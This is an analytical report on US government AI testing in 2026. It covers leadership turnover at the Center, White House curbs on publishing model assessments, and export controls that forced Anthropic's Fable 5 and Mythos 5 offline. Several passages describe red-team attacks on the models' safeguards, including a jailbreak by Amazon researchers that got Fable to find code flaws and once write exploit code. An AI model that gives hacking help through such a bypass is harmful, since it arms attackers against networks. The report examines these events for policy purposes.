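Fall had spent his career managing government science rather than building AI. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent more than three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Lutnick's department chose him to replace someone from outside the department. Immediately before taking over the Center, he was senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

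On 20 July 2026 the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary. The official added that Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman would serve as acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one "in the coming weeks".

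In April the department's spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring, without mentioning a short term. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was only ever a stopgap. The department may have planned a brief appointment and kept quiet about it, because an openly temporary director has less authority. But if it had been planning for his exit since April, it might have had a successor ready in July. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks after the resignation, the Associated Press reported that the Center still had no permanent leader and that Raman was still doing both jobs.

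Fall may have resigned for his own reasons. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration never disclosed why he left, and that it had recently sidelined the Center in some of its biggest AI decisions. Earlier in July, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the Center, despite the Center's work on hacking. A director could reasonably resign over being sidelined, but there is no evidence that Fall did.

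### How ethics rules handle a former employer

The White House may have been genuinely worried about Burns's conflicts of interest. The problem will come up again, because it is hard to find someone who understands frontier models and has never worked for a company that makes them. American ethics law has standard remedies for such conflicts that don't require the government to reject the candidate.

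The strictest rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. Officials may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own or a spouse's financial interests. If Burns had kept shares in Anthropic, he could not have supervised a test of an Anthropic model. He might also have had to stay away from tests of OpenAI's models, since a damaging report on a competitor could raise the value of his shares, and from some guidelines for frontier developers as a group. Those restrictions would have left him very little of the director's job to do. Small holdings in publicly traded companies can be exempt, but Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly.

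The usual solution is for the official to sell the shares. The government can issue a certificate that lets the official put off the capital gains tax if the money is reinvested in Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly because the company often controls who may buy them.

A separate impartiality rule applies even to officials with no financial holdings. For one year after leaving an employer, officials should normally recuse themselves from any matter in which that employer is a party, if a reasonable person would question their fairness. An evaluation of one Anthropic model would count as such a matter, but a guideline for the whole industry normally would not. An ethics officer can authorise the official to take part anyway if the government's need is great enough. The recusal lasts two years if the company gave the departing employee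 a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job.

Assuming Burns sold any shares he had and received no special payment, he would have had to let a deputy supervise tests of Anthropic's models until about April 2027. He could have supervised tests of OpenAI's models himself, because he had left that company more than a year earlier.

In April 2026, Burns's conflict of interest would have kept him, as the Center's director, from working on the case that most worried the government. Anthropic, his former employer, had just built Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it to only about 40 organisations. An official might sensibly have decided that the Center needed someone else. But Burns's years at Anthropic were on his public LinkedIn profile, so that official could have made the decision before hiring him, and the department could have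 given the conflict of interest as its reason.

### The objections to Paul Christiano

The institute had faced a dispute over a senior appointment once before. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected choice of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, a technical post under Kelly. Christiano had helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback while at OpenAI. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team tested models for dangerous abilities.

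According to the site's unnamed sources, the staff objected to his association with effective altruism because they thought it would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Raimondo appointed him in April despite the staff's objections.

Christiano also had a tie to Anthropic, as a former trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. He stepped down to take the government job. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, so his case was simpler than that of an employee with shares. But under the one-year rule, he would probably have needed to stay out of Anthropic matters until April 2025 unless an ethics officer cleared him. The institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet within that period.

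NIST's scientists worried about Christiano's beliefs but had no power to stop his appointment. The objections to Burns came from the White House, which was reportedly worried about where he had worked, and which could end his appointment in a week.

The scientists' complaint is also harder to remedy, because a director can stand aside from tests of one company's models but can't set aside his opinion of how dangerous AI is. Raimondo's department treated his link with Anthropic as fixable by a resignation. If the Post is right, the Trump White House treated a link with the same company as disqualifying.

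### Hostility, conflict of interest or disorder?

Hostility to Anthropic best fits the timing of Burns's removal, which came after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The White House was also more relaxed about other conflicts of interest, and had let its AI adviser, David Sacks, work on AI policy under an ethics waiver, a written permission to act on matters that touched his investments. If the administration had removed Burns because it was strict about industry ties in general, it would have had trouble defending Sacks's waiver.

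But the administration was divided over Anthropic. The National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview that same month, and the Commerce Department had itself picked Burns. By September Lutnick was telling Axios "We trust Anthropic" (*Lutnick*, 2026). He said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". His reasoning suggests that the objection to Anthropic was at least as much about obedience as about the risk of biased testing, and that a former Anthropic employee might have faced less opposition in September than in April.

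Hostility toward Anthropic does not explain the rest of the sequence. Fall had no known connection with the company, and a quarrel with it is no reason to leave the post empty for 14 months.

Ordinary disorder explains more of this turnover. In April 2025 Trump decided to replace Gary Shapley as acting head of the IRS three days after selecting him, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the choice. Shapley was a hero to conservatives, so his removal is very unlikely to have been a purge of the administration's opponents.

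Long vacancies are common too. By November 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA had gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed chief (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). CISA is a weaker comparison, though, because Trump resents the agency for debunking his claims about the 2020 election, and the neglect may have been deliberate.

AI policy was especially unsettled in the months around Burns's appointment. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks leaving, his colleague Sriram Krishnan preparing to leave, and a clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, officials had spent months fighting over how to handle Mythos, while Lutnick was largely uninvolved. The Information, as relayed by CNA, reported that a White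 House official later complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. It also reported that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the Center around the time of Burns's four days in the post. It is unclear whether the two events were connected.

In these conditions, a department could easily hire a director before anyone at the White House had looked at his CV. Burns most likely got the job because of this disorder and lost it because of hostility. That interpretation depends on the Post's report. Without it, the public facts would show only that the department changed its mind within days and wouldn't say why.

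If the report is right, the White House politicised the appointment by using its power over staffing to pursue a quarrel. Calling this partisan would be a stretch. The target was a company, and the replacement's main visible qualification, besides his science career, was that he had worked for Trump before.

### Recruitment and access to models

This record has probably affected recruitment, but there is little evidence to confirm it. A researcher at a frontier company would already have to take a large pay cut to join the Center, and can now expect to start on probation and perhaps lose the job within a week because of a former employer. The Associated Press mentions departures from the Center but gives no numbers or reasons. The long search for a permanent director could mean that good candidates are refusing the job or that officials cannot agree on one.

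The evidence about developers is better, and it suggests that the upheaval did not deter them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements less than two weeks after news broke that Fall had replaced Burns. They had presumably negotiated most of the terms earlier, so this shows only that the upheaval did not make them withdraw. Anthropic had the most reason to withdraw, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson called its partnership and OpenAI's "ongoing". By the time Fall's post had been empty for a few weeks, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

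## Who decides what the testers publish and to whom they report?

Formally, the Center's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. According to press reports from 2026, White House officials took over some of the decisions this chain used to make, mostly without announcing it. The evidence is therefore uneven, so the table grades each main claim by its best support.

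| Date in 2026 | Claim | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Official document |
| May | White House officials told the Center to remove the announcement | Anonymous sources |
| 2 June | Trump put the Treasury and security agencies in charge of a new testing scheme | Official document |
| By 9 June | White House officials told the Center to stop publishing model assessments | Anonymous sources |
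| August | Members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped | News report that names no members |
| 4 October | Trump created the Super Intelligence Force | On-record statement |
| 12 October | The White House planned to bring in three of the Center's senior officials | Anonymous source |
| 16 October | The Commerce Department had answered none of a senior Democrat's requests | On-record statement by the Democrat |
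| 6 November | Trump named a new chief of staff, to whom the Force will report | Official document |
| 8 November | Someone had asked the Center's officials to report informally to a White House office | Two anonymous former officials |

### The May announcement and the June order

The announcement of the three agreements was soon taken down, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. They said White House officials had told the Center to remove it while the administration finished an executive order on AI. The Journal's article is available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

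Reporters had already covered the agreements and Microsoft had published its own announcement, so removing the page could not have kept them secret. Officials may have wanted the Center to stop advertising an arrangement that the coming order might replace. But if the account is accurate, the White House was deciding what the Center could post before Trump had signed the order.

The order took two attempts. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House invited top AI executives to an event in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes, described in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to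 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, who heads the Center's own department, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building was a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities passed a certain threshold. The NSA's director would decide, with the help of classified benchmarks. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

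The order never mentions the Center. NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the list of people the NSA's director should consult before designating a model includes no Commerce official. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from the same month, deals with AI in national security. Its fifteen addressees include the director of the government's personnel office but not the Commerce Secretary.

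Trump's order directs agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and includes no provision for telling the public. But it doesn't forbid the Center to publish, and its new benchmarks cover only hacking, while the Center also tests for biological and chemical risks. An official who wanted to stop all of the Center's model assessments would therefore have had to go beyond the order.

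### The halt to publication

The Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the Center to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The Center was still testing models internally and working with other agencies.

The White House's only on-record reply came from a spokeswoman, Liz Huston. She called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The technology site Gizmodo reported in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* that the White House and the Center did not immediately respond to its questions. Transformer also reported the halt in July, though it may have relied on the Journal's reporting.

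If there was a ban, it was partial or temporary. In July the Center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that on 27 July NIST unveiled a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The Associated Press wrote in November that the Center "has stopped publishing its research", which could be true only of the months since July.

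Officials may have lifted the ban after a few weeks, exempted foreign models from it, or approved the two July reports individually. An exemption for foreign models would be the most troubling, because the public would then read about the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones. It would also be easy to defend under the AI Action Plan. But the June instruction cannot fully explain the shortage of reports on American models, because the Center's pre-deployment reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both date from 2024.

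### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, according to Garance Burke of the Associated Press. Burke does not name the members or quote their questions.

In the best-documented follow-up, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 16 October about all of her unanswered requests. She complained that his department had "failed to produce a single responsive document, communication, or record" and had not formally replied to her in nearly two years. She gave him until 6 November. The extracts in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) do not mention the Center, so it is unclear whether the outstanding requests included questions about the halt. Burke wrote about the congressional questions two days after the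 deadline and reported no reply.

The department's silence is weak evidence that it was hiding something about AI testing. Lofgren sent a similar complaint to the Energy Secretary on the same day, which suggests that the administration was ignoring Democratic letters in general. She was also writing as a member of the minority, which cannot issue subpoenas. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, so House Democrats should be able to subpoena the documents from January.

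### Co-managers and an informal reporting line

In October, The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the Center to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. Its source was an unnamed White House official. According to CNA, the report did not name the officials who would move, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could immediately be reached for comment.

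If Lutnick had already invited both men to co-manage the Center, as the same report claimed, Cairncross was not an outsider when he told the testers in June to stop publishing, and his instruction would be easier to defend as legitimate direction. But the claim comes from an unnamed Commerce official, who had an obvious interest in presenting the loss of control as the Secretary's own idea. Lutnick also does not seem to have announced the co-management, although he did announce the tasks he gave the Center in 2025.

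Burke's article of 8 November describes a request to report informally to a White House office. Her sources, two former officials, asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The article does not identify the office or the person who made the request, and the White House did not respond to Burke's specific questions about the Center.

The two reports fit together well and may describe the same change at different stages. If so, "informally" could mean that the White House had not finished the paperwork. The reports may also share sources, so the second is weaker confirmation of the first than it looks. No known official document records either change.

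The Center's informal ties to Kratsios's office could make it unclear who is responsible for a missing report. A White House official could ask for a delay in a phone call, and Arvind Raman, who runs both NIST and the Center, would still have to answer for the delay. If the Center formally belonged to Kratsios's office, Congress would know whom to question.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes much of the post. The Force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

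Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force. Trump named three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also to be members. None of the six works in the Commerce Department.

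So far the Force looks more like a coordinating committee than a testing body. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that Trump's post gave no indication of what authority or oversight duties it would have. Clayton told the Journal that the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about AI-related hacks and other incidents.

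Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force had formally adopted the charter by mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days should end in February 2027. There is no public evidence that the Force controls the Center, but any recommendation about the federal role in AI will probably affect the Center.

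Trump wrote that the Force's leaders would report to him and his chief of staff, then Susie Wiles. On 6 November the White House (2026) announced that Stephen Miller would succeed her. Miller, best known as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, was due to take over three days later, according to KJZZ's *Stephen Miller will replace Susie Wiles as Trump's chief of staff* (2026).

Miller's new office matters to AI testing because the Force reports to it. Under the June order, the lead agencies also had to consult it, through Cairncross, when they designed the voluntary scheme. There is no sign that Miller has taken any interest in the Center. David Cohen, a political scientist who studies the chief of staff's job, told NPR that the holder is a "very important gatekeeper" of the president's time and information and is supposed to be a neutral broker. Wiles had also come from Trump's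 campaigns, so the office was not apolitical before Miller arrived.

The Force's most recent public step was a meeting on 3 December with the six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the resulting deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should have met to review compliance. The companies will arrange all of these checks themselves, and CNA's list includes no task for the Center.

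### Which reasons would justify withholding a summary?

No official has publicly explained the June halt. The possible reasons are the security of sensitive findings, the need to set up the new scheme first, and poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These come from the order, the Journal's sources and the White House official who spoke to The Information.

Security is a good reason to withhold details. A full report on a model's hacking ability might reveal an unpatched flaw in widely used software, a prompt that reliably gets around the model's safeguards, or the tasks in a private benchmark. The June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches, so testers have somewhere to report flaws that are still dangerous. Once a flaw is patched, there is much less reason to keep it secret.

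Security is a much weaker reason to withhold a summary. An attacker would learn almost nothing if the Center reported that it had tested a new model for two weeks, that the model had completed 14 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, and that the developer had fixed the two most serious weaknesses. The July report on GLM-5.2 disclosed about as much, since it gave an exploit-building score even for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Officials allowed that figure a month after the reported halt, so it is hard to see why similar figures for other American models would be too dangerous to publish.

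Sometimes publishing even the conclusion is dangerous. If testers find that a model anyone can already download gives real help with a nerve agent, a summary would tell would-be poisoners which model to get, and the developer could not recall the copies. But this argument for withholding findings applies mainly to open-weight models, which are the ones the Center has continued to publish about. With a closed model, the developer can usually repair the safeguards before the Center publishes.

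The commercial argument for withholding results is stronger. The order provides for protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and a company might refuse to lend testers an unreleased model if they could publish the results before launch. Delaying publication until release would address most of this concern. Whether a developer can block a summary after that depends on the undisclosed terms of agreements like those made in May.

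Setting up the new scheme could justify a short pause in publishing. If the Center had published its own scores in June while the NSA was still working out thresholds, companies might have received conflicting signals about the same model. That problem should have eased after the order's deadline of 1 August, so officials would need a different reason to extend the pause into the autumn.

Poor coordination is a reason to change who approves a report or to give other agencies a week to comment on it. It might even justify moving three people elsewhere in Washington, but it does not justify withholding a finished summary from the public, because agencies that disagree can settle the disagreement or publish it. The White House official cited poor coordination as a reason for moving the Center's leaders, not for the halt. If Cairncross and Kratsios had in fact been co-managing the Center since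 the spring, they were presumably responsible for some of the coordination problems.

The three reasons would justify redactions, some delay and occasionally withholding a whole report, but not withholding every summary for months. The administration may have a better reason that it has not given, and it may have been less restrictive than the Journal's sources feared.

### What outsiders cannot check

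No source found for this report shows that anyone altered a finding on political orders, and neither Burke nor the Journal describes such a case. The allegations concern whether the Center may publish and whom its staff report to. An official could interfere with both without changing any test scores.

Without publication, outsiders could not tell a softened finding from an honest one. Suppose the testers warned in May that a new American model could break into hospital networks, and the company released it in June. A reader of the public documents could not tell whether the company had fixed the problem, whether the warning had reached the president, or whether someone between the testers and the president had changed "serious" to "moderate". The company's safety documents might help, but the company chooses what goes into them.

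Publication also lets other people find honest mistakes, as well as exaggerations like Lutnick's about DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check a conclusion released without the work behind it. At the December meeting, according to CNA, members of the Force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but CNA's account does not identify the agency that reached it or the evidence it used.

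## Did test results decide which AI models the US government restricted in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of two American companies within two weeks of each other, through an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Both companies had testing agreements with the Center and had shown their models to the government before release. The cases therefore give some idea of how much an evaluation counts when senior officials want to act quickly.

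### The quarrel with Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump wrote on social media that the government "will not do business with them again!" and directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

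Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American business before. The designation barred the military from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in two federal courts. In March, US District Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's directive to the agencies, according to Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

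The contract dispute was about what the government could do with the models, and public accounts of it mention no evaluation by the Center. Some of the hostility toward Anthropic was older than the dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering" about AI, and he had previously called it "woke".

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met with White House officials several times, and both sides called the meetings productive. Even Sacks said he would give Anthropic credit this time, because its warnings about hacking were "more on the real side".

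The improvement didn't last. Anthropic was sharing Mythos with selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to the company said that Anthropic had cut the firm off without any such threat.

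The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model. If so, some officials wanted the restriction before anyone had found the fault that later became the reason for it.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters, and only trusted partners could use it.

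Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's filters, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent, but Politico's source said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

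The next morning Bessent met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other senior officials. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei had three calls later that day with officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was too narrow to be a serious danger, and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

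A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic said there had been no begging, only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Amodei did not promise to withdraw the model.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about ten that night it had shut both models down for everyone.

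Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

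Mayer Brown considered both uses new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### What had the government tested?

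The government knew something about Fable before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. No one found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

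According to Transformer, the Center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. The Center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the Center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Politico's list of the officials on the calls does not include Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, almost three days after the models went offline.

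The test result that prompted officials to act came from engineers at Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, and reached the cabinet by telephone. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at the result and that officials felt they had "proof". Three people familiar with the government's thinking said other companies had also raised concerns.

There is still dispute over how alarming the finding was. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, the company added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

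Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily check its claim by giving the same prompts to the other models. The administration has not published the report or a rebuttal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

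Anthropic also wrote that researchers from the Center had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Center has not published a statement confirming this. If it is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the cabinet. But they may have formed that view only after the order, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious weakness.

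### How Anthropic got its models back

Mythos became available again before Fable. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, as Reddie reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use it too. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

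Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

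Testing seems to have mattered more in lifting the restriction than in imposing it, because there was a specific fault to fix and the Center had tested the repair. But Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms friendlier to industry, closer to Sacks's views.

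Lutnick led talks on access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France. The episode also revived his standing in the White House, where people had considered him "on the outs", according to Axios. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

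On 26 June OpenAI began what it called a limited preview, at the government's request, for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). He said publicly that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

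The Center tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decided when to release models.

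That was true of the law, because Trump's June executive order had ruled out compulsory licences for new models, but it is less convincing as a description of what had happened. A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a request.

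| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Use by foreign military intelligence | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Evidence cited | Amazon's jailbreak, which the NSA reviewed | Previews of the model's abilities |
| Form of restriction | Compulsory licence, three days after release | Request, before release |
| Length | Fable: 19 days offline. Mythos: 14 days until approval for the first partners | 13 days from limited preview to planned public release |
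| The Center's part | Apparently tested before the order, with little influence on it; tested the repair | Tested during the preview |
| Political relations | Lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting; accusations of leftist bias | Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit |

The delays were of similar length, but OpenAI only had to postpone a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, a few weeks after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

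### The security case for the order

The administration had good reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of its technology to those of a nuclear bomb. Anthropic justified releasing Fable by saying that its safeguards would hold. Two days later, one of the company's largest investors reported that they had failed, and the National Security Agency, which has extensive expertise in hacking, took the report seriously.

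Officials also had reason to doubt that Anthropic knew who its users were. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. If a hostile intelligence service has such a model for even a weekend, it can find flaws in foreign networks to exploit for years. Officials cannot undo that damage if they wait for a full evaluation, but they can restore a company's access to its product after a weekend.

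Congress had never given any agency the power to order Fable off the market, so Lutnick used the export controls available to him. Mayer Brown doubted much of his legal reasoning but thought the public record of the models' abilities gave some basis for the fear about military intelligence. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had fixed the fault. Officials who wanted to ruin the company could have kept them in place much longer.

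The concern about China also explains why the government blocked Mythos, which the jailbreak does not. Mythos was already restricted to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards to get around, so a flaw in Fable's filters was no reason to block it, but doubts about those partners were. The order in which the models returned fits this explanation, because Mythos came back once officials had settled who could use it, and Fable came back once Anthropic had repaired the filter.

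The security case is weaker on evidence and fairness. If weaker models could do what Fable did in Amazon's test, withdrawing Fable took little away from an attacker. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June, and it is hard for a company to fix a fault without a description of it. The order also targeted foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the decision "baffling". He pointed out that the administration was willing to loosen export controls on advanced chips to China while denying close allies a model they used for defence.

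### Did politics make the difference?

Officials' own remarks are the best evidence that hostility toward Anthropic influenced the order. One told Axios that "everybody" had considered Anthropic a bad actor, that some colleagues had wanted to give it a chance, and that "They screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be the answer. According to the same article, Anthropic made matters worse by enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". That is the most clearly partisan complaint in the episode, but Anthropic enlisted the expert after the order, so the complaint can't have caused it.

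Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are self-interested, but some facts support them. Bessent and Wiles had helped repair relations with Anthropic in the spring, so they are unlikely to have been continuing Hegseth's feud. OpenAI was on much better terms with the president, yet the government held back its model too. Axios' source said OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so the government probably didn't add the request later to make that action look even-handed.

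Cooperation could also explain why the government gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request, since OpenAI agreed to wait and Amodei did not. But waiting is much easier before a launch than after one, and OpenAI knew what had happened to the last company that argued. It is plausible that distrust from the earlier quarrels made officials less patient with Amodei than they would have been with Altman, but no document shows this.

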